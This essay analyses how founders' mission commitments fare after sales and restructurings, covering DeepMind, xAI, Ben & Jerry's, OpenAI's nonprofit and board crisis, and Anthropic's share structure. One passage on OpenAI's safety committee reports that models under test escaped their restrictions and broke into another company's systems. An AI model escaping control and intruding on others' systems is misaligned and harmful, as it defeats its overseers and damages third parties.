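In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. If DeepMind built artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, the agreement would put the ethics board in control of it. This gave DeepMind more protection than WhatsApp's users had, because a party to an agreement can sue to enforce it. But Google now owned DeepMind and paid its bills, so DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent. Google never published the agreement or named the board's members, and outsiders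 could not tell whether the board was doing anything.

DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a separate legal structure, evidently because they did not think the agreement was enough. According to The Wall Street Journal (2021), they proposed something close to a nonprofit, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021. A council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

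Google had good reason to refuse to give up control of DeepMind. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. Few owners would pay so much for research and then let others control the results. Control became more valuable after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, put DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in charge, and had the combined group build its Gemini models.

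The public has benefited from Google's money. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and scientists can use the predictions for free. Hassabis and a colleague received a share of a 2024 Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. It is hard to see how an independent DeepMind would have paid for this work.

Google most clearly broke its promise of a military ban, since it signed a Pentagon contract in 2026. It may have formally kept its promise to set up an ethics board. The condition for giving that board control over artificial general intelligence may not have arisen, and Google never agreed to independence.

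### xAI drops its legal status

Elon Musk registered his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. Nevada law requires such a company to aim for a "material positive impact on society and the environment". As in Delaware, members of the public cannot sue if the company falls short of this aim.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its own founding mission.

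xAI made this decision almost two years before SpaceX bought it, so no new owner forced the change. The sale, in February 2026, valued xAI at $250 billion, and Musk controlled both companies. By then, xAI had no special legal status for SpaceX to preserve or remove.

xAI did not explain its decision publicly. Dropping the status freed its directors from the duty to weigh the public benefit, and freed the company from publishing reports on its social and environmental performance. It also raised $6 billion that month, but there is no evidence that investors asked for the change.

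Losing benefit corporation status may have made little practical difference at xAI. In 2025 environmental groups accused the company of running dozens of gas turbines without permits at its data centre in Memphis. Local officials said temporary turbines did not need permits, and later approved 15 turbines. Neighbours could not have used benefit corporation law to stop the turbines even if xAI had kept its status. xAI also continued to benefit the public in some ways, such as by releasing an older version of its Grok model for anyone to download.

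### Ben & Jerry's independent board

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is not a technology company, but its founders obtained much stronger terms than any of the others. Unilever bought it in 2000 for $43.60 a share, nearly 25% above the market price according to CNN (2000). Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield said they would have preferred to stay independent but hoped Unilever would spread their social mission, according to Food Online (2000).

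Ben & Jerry's founders, like craigslist's, wanted to bind whoever came after them, but in their case the buyer agreed to this in a contract. The merger agreement, a court exhibit in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022), gave Ben & Jerry's its own board of 11 members. Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, could choose only one of them. Seven "Class I" directors nominated people for their own seats, and Conopco had to elect those people. Conopco also promised not to remove any director unless a majority of that director's class asked it to.

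Ben & Jerry's board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever ran the finances and operations. The board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark. One of Unilever's lawyers said of the arrangement, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes him and argues that Unilever later tried to do that.

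The agreement's weak point was a clause near the end about who could enforce it. Directors could sue over appointments and removals, and the company's charitable foundation could enforce a section about itself. Two named people could enforce promises about staff benefits and a social venture fund, with Conopco paying their reasonable legal fees. Two directors had a much narrower right to sue than Food Online reported in 2000, when it said they could do so if Unilever violated the agreement. Under the clause, only the parties to the agreement could enforce the board's authority over the mission. Those parties were Conopco, a shell company it used for the purchase, and Ben & Jerry's, which Conopco now owned.

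### Twenty years of peace, then a dispute over Israel

The arrangement worked for a long time. According to the foundation's brief, the board prevented a Vermont factory from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. Unilever paid the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's rights in Israel to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who could keep selling the ice cream in the West Bank. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale. Unilever gained a way out of a costly political dispute by overriding the Ben & Jerry's board on trademark licensing, one of the subjects the contract had assigned to the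 board.

The two sides settled that December. According to the foundation, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority, give $5 million to organisations chosen by its chair, Anuradha Mittal, and pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

The independent directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking statements about a ceasefire in Gaza and later added a complaint about a post criticising Donald Trump. They also said it had forced out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denies censoring the company and says that Stever resigned voluntarily. Unilever stood to gain from silence because it sells soap and food to people of every political opinion and was preparing to list its ice cream business separately. The brief alleges that a Unilever executive warned Stever that the board's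 behaviour would make the listing harder.

### Magnum replaces the directors

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of just under 20%. Within days, Magnum introduced rules on who could serve on the Ben & Jerry's board. Bloomberg Government's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that a retroactive nine-year term limit disqualified three directors, including Mittal. By late January, six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had links to the owners.

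The directors argue that Magnum in effect removed them. The merger agreement defines an "ineligible director" only as someone who obstructed or publicly criticised the original sale. According to the brief, Magnum replies that the owner lawfully amended the bylaws and that the directors gave up any right to object. Magnum also called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they attacked her for supporting Palestinian rights.

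The Ben & Jerry's Foundation lost its funding after an audit backed by Unilever. Reuters' *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026) reports that the audit found weak financial controls and governance, which the foundation disputes. Magnum then told the foundation to leave its offices by July 2026. Alfred (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute*, writes that $600,000 a year in grants to Vermont organisations was at risk. The foundation's $68 million averages about $2.8 million a year, less than 0.3% of the brand's current annual revenue. Magnum therefore probably did not cut the funding mainly to save money, though it might reasonably refuse to fund a charity whose accounts it distrusts.

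### The ruling of August 2026

On August 21, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that, under the agreement's "plain meaning", neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, including over Unilever's alleged censorship of the company (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He did not decide whether the censorship had occurred.

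The judge acknowledged that the clauses giving the board its authority "are in tension with" those limiting the directors' power to sue, as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). In practice, the board had authority over the mission, but only Ben & Jerry's could go to court to defend that authority, and it would have to sue its own owner.

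The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed settlement payments in their own names. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant, and the parties had not settled by early December. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now question whether the structure could ever have lasted. Founders negotiating a similar deal could avoid this one's main defects by giving an outside body the right to enforce every mission clause, banning new eligibility rules without the directors' consent, and having the buyer pay the foundation a lump sum at the start so that nobody could cut off its funding later. A buyer would probably offer less for a company with those terms.

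Magnum says Ben & Jerry's is thriving. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports sales growth of 9% so far in 2026 and annual revenue of more than $1 billion. The chief executive, Jochanan Senf, says the company still pursues its social mission and points to its support for refugees in Britain. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that three new independent directors joined in August with experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech. Cohen says Magnum's only mission is profit. *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026) reports that the founders are trying to separate the brand from Magnum.

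Strong sales show that most customers have stayed, but not whether the mission has survived. A better sign of that will be whether the new directors ever publish something Magnum would prefer they didn't.

### Why famous cases exaggerate the failure rate

All five companies abandoned or weakened a commitment, but this does not show that nearly all companies do. These cases are useful because they are well known, involve fairly specific promises and cover several kinds of protection. Most are well known because something went wrong, whereas a buyer that keeps its word for 20 years rarely makes the news.

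Selective press coverage can make broken promises look much more common than they are. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies whose founders made a promise when they sold, 20 companies break it within ten years. Journalists cover 18 of the 20 broken promises but only 8 of the 80 that are kept. A reader who knows all 26 published cases will think that 69% of the companies broke their promises, when the true figure is 20%.

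Other errors make broken promises seem rarer than they are. Nobody outside xAI seems to have noticed its change of status for more than a year, and other companies may have dropped commitments that no reporter ever checked. A promise such as "our values will not change" is also so vague that a buyer can hardly break it. But these errors probably do not cancel out the first one, because the press is so likely to report a famous company's broken promise.

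### What a fair sample would need

Researchers would have to choose the companies before finding out what happened to them. They could list every technology company sold for more than $100 million between 2005 and 2015, and collect the promises in each announcement, contract and charter. They would also need to follow every company for the same length of time, because WhatsApp's promise about advertising would count as kept in a ten-year study but broken in a twelve-year one.

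A study of whether promises survive a sale should include similar companies that nobody bought. Google dropped its pledge on weapons without changing owners, so some promises that fail after a sale would have failed anyway.

Five cases are far too few to compare types of protection. If 40% of companies with only a public statement broke their promises, and 20% of those with an enforceable contract did, researchers would need about 80 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few founders have negotiated a contract like Ben & Jerry's, so there may not be enough examples for such a study.

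Even a large sample could mislead, because founders who expect a buyer to break its promises will bargain hardest for a contract. Contracts would then be more common in the riskiest sales, and could appear to fail often even if they helped. Researchers could partly correct for this by estimating how much each buyer stood to gain, as of the day of the sale, from breaking its promise. For WhatsApp, they could start by comparing the sale price of $42 per user with the fee of 99 cents a year.

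## Whether a mission-holding body can refuse investors and staff

OpenAI's nonprofit board once had far stronger rights than the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's. It could dismiss the chief executive of the business without approval from investors, employees or a court. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, but within five days he was set to return and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The nonprofit now has narrower powers, but two state attorneys general can help enforce them.

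### The nonprofit and the first dispute over control

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. They registered it in Delaware as a nonprofit without stock, so nobody could own shares in it. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's first tax filings gave its goal as benefiting humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more money than donors were likely to give, and discussed starting a for-profit company. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) summarises the different accounts they later gave a jury of what went wrong. Altman and Brockman said Musk demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to fold it into Tesla. Musk, who had donated $38 million, said he left because the others wanted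 a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. On either account, the argument was at least partly about who would own or control the new company.

Altman told the jury that the founders didn't think such powerful AI should be under one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That reason for refusing applies to any controlling founder. The founders chose to leave control with the nonprofit's board, most of whose members would have no financial stake in the business.

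### A company with capped profits

In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled. Investors and employees could share the subsidiary's profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would receive any profits above the cap. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples for later investors.

Suppose an investor pays *I* for a fraction *q* of the profits, and the cap is *m* times *I*. The price values the whole company at *V* = *I* / *q*. If the company eventually pays out a total of *D*, the investor reaches the cap when

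*q* × *D* > *m* × *I*

and so when *D* is greater than *m* × *V*. An investor who paid $10 million for 1% valued the company at $1 billion. With a cap of 100, this investor could receive at most $1 billion, and would reach that limit only after the company had paid out $100 billion. Someone who invested at a valuation of $100 billion with a cap of 10 would reach the limit only after $1 trillion.

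The cap therefore did little to reduce the pressure for profit in OpenAI's early years, because until investors reached it, they gained as much from each extra dollar of profit as ordinary shareholders would. It was meant to stop a small group from keeping nearly all the gains if AI became enormously profitable. OpenAI reportedly weakened that protection in 2023 by letting the caps rise 20% a year from 2025, which would make them about six times as high after ten years.

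The nonprofit had other protections. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, and Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would decide what to do with it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat or vote. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. In a statement quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), they accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples.

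More of the directors' reasons came out later. In 2024 Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Sutskever testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. But the directors told staff almost none of this at the time.

The dismissal endangered the sale of employees' shares, at a reported valuation of about $86 billion. Shares expected to sell for $1 million would have been worth about $340,000 at the price earlier that year. On November 20 Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them there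 were jobs for everyone.

Late the next day, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. But the directors won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and the new board commissioned an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale.

OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. The review found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. It found that they had dismissed him because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. They had moved quickly, without warning key people or letting Altman respond, and had not expected the company to become unstable.

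The directors were not trying to stop a dangerous product, so the episode is an indirect test of whether a board can put its mission ahead of money. However, part-time directors cannot supervise safety if they don't trust what the chief executive tells them. Since the board could not dismiss Altman for lack of trust, it would probably also have struggled to dismiss him over safety.

### Why the board could not hold out

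Legally, the directors could have refused to leave. They would then have controlled an organisation with computing contracts and valuable models but hardly any staff. According to the staff letter, the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This position is coherent if the company is doing more harm than good, but the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to most of OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit would have had no power over them there.

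Altman's power came from employees who were willing to follow him and an investor that could employ them all, rather than from votes or, by his own account, from shares. This makes the episode the best single case for the "amoral drift" argument, though a board that had explained itself and prepared staff for the change might have done better.

A board can hold a right it cannot afford to use. Suppose a charity appoints most of Larkspur's directors, and they think a new chief executive would bring patients a benefit worth 20 points. If the staff leave in protest, patients lose a service worth 80 points and get no benefit from the change. With a chance *r* that the staff leave, dismissal is worthwhile when

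20 × (1 − *r*) > 80 × *r*

and so when *r* is below 20%. If nearly all the staff have signed a letter threatening to leave, the directors should back down, even if they were right about the chief executive.

Suppose the directors want to delay a product until someone has checked it for dangerous mistranslations, which would be worth 5 points. By the same calculation, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a walkout is below about 6%. But very few people would resign over a month's delay, so the directors can probably use this smaller power. OpenAI's board also had the legal authority to order a delay in 2023, but it could have used that authority only if managers had told it about a product in time.

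### Money that depended on a new structure

After 2023, investors made some of their money conditional on changing OpenAI's structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

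In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and pursued charitable work in areas such as health and education. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from campaigners including former OpenAI employees, argued that the nonprofit would break its duty to the public by giving up control of the business.

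OpenAI dropped this part of the plan in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its board had decided to keep control after "serious deliberation" and talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. They had leverage because they supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, and they did not depend on OpenAI's staff or investors as its board did.

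The investors got ordinary shares without caps, the part of the plan that mattered most to their returns. The company was still not free of the nonprofit, but SoftBank finalised its $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to Bizz Buzz. This is a counterexample to the claim that a company must accept whatever its investors want. It also suggests that a mission-holding body is better able to refuse investors when a public official can back it up.

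### What the nonprofit received in 2025

OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalisation, on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

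Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit reportedly had about 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps. Whether 26% is better depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. OpenAI has not published the caps, so the table is based on an assumed combined cap of $1 trillion for everyone else.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms |
|---|---|---|
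| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the old terms would pay the Foundation more once total profits passed about $1.35 trillion. The new terms give it more money in ordinary outcomes and less in the extreme ones that the caps were designed for.

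The new terms also give the Foundation a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) raises the concern that the warrant encourages the Foundation to favour speed when the public needs caution. The concern is reasonable, though the warrant depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so a release that raised it briefly in 2027 would not help the Foundation qualify.

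The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of share, Class N, much like the special share that Larkspur could issue to a charity. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still keep this control.

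The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires the Foundation's written approval for six actions, including changing the mission, selling the company and creating other shares that carry votes for directors. The Foundation can also block changes that specifically harm its Class N rights, "including by way of merger or otherwise". That wording closes the merger loophole that Business Law Today warned investors about.

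Other shareholders' only recourse is to remove directors, which takes a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to the stakes at closing, shareholders other than the Foundation hold 74% of them, and about 90% of those votes would be needed to remove a director the Foundation supports. Microsoft alone could prevent a removal by siding with the Foundation. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so other shareholders could not install their own directors.

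### Conditions set by the attorneys general

The attorneys general required a stricter duty than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

However, the rule covers only "safety and security" issues. OpenAI has not published a definition of that term, and many decisions could be classified either way. Holding back a model that helps people make weapons clearly counts, but lobbying against a safety law may not, although it could affect the public more than any single model release.

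| Decision | Who normally makes it | What the Foundation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Chief executive or a delegate | Delay or halt the release |
| Appointing company directors | Foundation | Choose all of them |
| Changing the mission or selling the company | Company's board and shareholders | Refuse |
| Prices, products and lobbying | Company's managers and board | Replace directors |

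Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, notes that the board still decides how to weigh the public's interests and what to report about them. He also told Fortune that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, which makes it harder to hold directors accountable for safety. The attorneys general's conditions partly address this concern because they impose safety duties that do not depend on the mission's wording.

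OpenAI must also publish its 2018 Charter, in which it promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Keeping this promise would cost investors heavily. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding.

Under its agreement with California, the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general cannot veto such a change outright, but would have time to sue. Neither side can end the agreement alone. WhatsApp's users and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no official who would get such notice and have time to sue.

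### The power to halt a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get, but cannot vote.

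Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, had caused others by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) treats this as an encouraging sign but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee asked for the delays. They may have lasted days or months, and may have cost OpenAI a lot of money or almost none.

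The committee normally checks decisions made by others. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Stokel-Walker explains, an internal group assesses a model's risks and Altman or a delegate decides whether to release it. The committee needs to know enough to disagree with that decision. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff to help supervise the company, though it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit at the trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety".

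In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restrictions and broken into another company's systems. It said the committee would oversee its investigation, but has not said whether managers told the committee about earlier warning signs. A power to halt releases would have come too late to prevent the break-in, because OpenAI had not yet released some of the models involved. The committee's wider authority over safety practices might have helped if its members had known what was happening.

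### The same people on two boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. They must serve the mission on the Foundation's board, but on the company's board they must also consider shareholders, except on questions of safety and security. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and directors who attend both boards' meetings know more about the business. But if they approve a risky plan at the company, they must then judge their own decision at the Foundation.

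In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer, to both boards. In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led such research at OpenAI. He serves only on the Foundation's board and joined the safety committee.

Christiano was appointed a month before the deadline for having a second director who served only the Foundation. California's agreement refers to a "current" director, which, read strictly, might mean OpenAI should have moved an existing director into that role, but Delaware's condition has no such wording. According to the published appointments, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. They could outvote Kolter and Christiano whenever the Foundation chose the company's directors, so in practice they can reappoint themselves.

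Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the new terms protect the mission better than the original proposal did. She also doubted that directors with seats on both boards could ignore the money, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted the for-profit structure undone and $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He also accused Microsoft of helping by making a 2023 investment that he said led OpenAI to remove its profit caps.

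In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

A claim of breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years. Musk sued in August 2024, so he had to show that his claim arose after August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until the 2023 investment. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's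 answer.

The verdict shows how hard it can be to challenge mission drift in court. A donor may have little harm to point to after the first small change, and may be too late to sue by the time the change is obvious. OpenAI argued that Musk instead waited so that he could use the lawsuit against a competitor. The case does not establish that the restructuring was proper, and California's attorney general can still act. According to Bracy, the attorney general's office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI.

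### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing the work needed on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

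OpenAI may also have delayed its listing for financial reasons. By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Altman's reason may be sincere, but trouble selling shares privately would have given OpenAI cause to wait anyway.

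The Foundation's current percentage stake in OpenAI is unclear because OpenAI has published the figure only as of the restructuring and has since issued more shares. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which would be about 23% of a company worth $852 billion. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held.

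Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the company reportedly gave him none in the restructuring. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. The public version of the listing papers will have to show what the directors and top executives own, which should make clear what Altman holds.

### The case that the Foundation has more usable power

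In 2023 the board used its most drastic power, removing a popular chief executive without preparing anyone. The Foundation now has a committee whose job is to make smaller interventions, and OpenAI appears to have obeyed it at least twice. As in the Larkspur example, staff are far less likely to walk out over a delayed release than over the loss of their chief executive. Each accepted delay may also make the next one easier, because managers learn to plan for delays.

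The Foundation also has outside support through its agreement with California. If employees demanded that it give up its veto, the directors could answer that they cannot end the agreement alone. Investors who dislike the arrangement have less cause to complain, because the terms were public before SoftBank and others paid for their shares.

Finally, the Foundation could become much less dependent on the company. Selling 1% of its stake would raise about $2 billion, enough to hire its own safety researchers and lawyers for many years. The old nonprofit had hardly any money of its own. The Foundation would still need access to OpenAI's models and staff, but the company has to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say if they disagree.

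### The case that it has less

The old board controlled the whole business and had a duty to put the mission first in every decision. The Foundation can rely on that duty only in decisions about safety and security, and it no longer has a reserved right to decide what happens to AGI. If it objects to the company's decisions on other matters, it can replace the company's directors, but most of the people who would vote on replacing them are those directors themselves.

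The Class N share may even protect managers more than the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special votes for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by Musk. If the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their control prevents shareholders from replacing them but doesn't make them any more likely to put the public first. They would then be in much the same position as a controlling founder.

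The Foundation also has more to lose by refusing. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a 23% stake would fall by $23 billion, over 500 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. A director could believe that this money would do more good than the delay. The attorneys general's conditions forbid that reasoning on safety questions, but it would be hard to prove that a director had relied on it.

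The new structure does not remove the pressures that defeated the old board. OpenAI still needs outside capital, and its staff can still find other jobs. The restructuring has given the Foundation better tools for ordinary disagreements, but probably not for another confrontation like the one in 2023. A stock market listing could make such a confrontation more likely, because halting a release would immediately lower the price of shares that employees were free to sell. It could also reduce the staff's leverage, since employees who had already sold their shares would have less to lose if the Foundation refused to back down.

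## Whether founders and a trust can check each other

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, divides control between two separate groups. Its founders can win any general shareholder vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no Anthropic shares, chooses most of the directors. In principle, each group could stop the other from abandoning Anthropic's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

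The founders had no special votes until Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That is about $93.5 billion, more than SpaceX raised in June. Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's structure "novel". The structure separates votes from profits more completely than ordinary dual-class shares do, because three of the five classes have no claim on profits.

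| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
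| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share carries 501 votes for every 499 that the Class A shares carry, so Anthropic can issue any number of Class A shares without weakening the founders' control. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly 10% of the company.

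The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, and the founders cannot vote on them. However, Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. Without that seat, the trust would hold only three of the seven, so its majority depends partly on that approval.

### How seven founders share one vote

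The founders' company has seven members: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to cast the Class F votes, and Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four can therefore control the general vote. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

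If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which lets the other shareholders decide. This will rarely happen while there are seven members, because a yes-or-no vote among seven can only tie if somebody abstains. It becomes more likely if a departure leaves an even number. The founders would still have some influence in a deadlock through their Class A shares. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold about a third of the equity in non-voting shares, so the founders' tenth carries roughly 15% of the Class A votes. Dario Amodei also has irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

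The Class F share lapses once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This is a kind of event-based sunset clause, and it stops the founders' heirs from inheriting control. But the clause sets no time limit, and control can become more concentrated before the share lapses. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could decide every general shareholder vote.

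After the Class F share lapses, Class A shareholders would elect three directors and the trust, whose share has no expiry date, would still elect four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that the trust will run it after that.

### Who chooses the trustees

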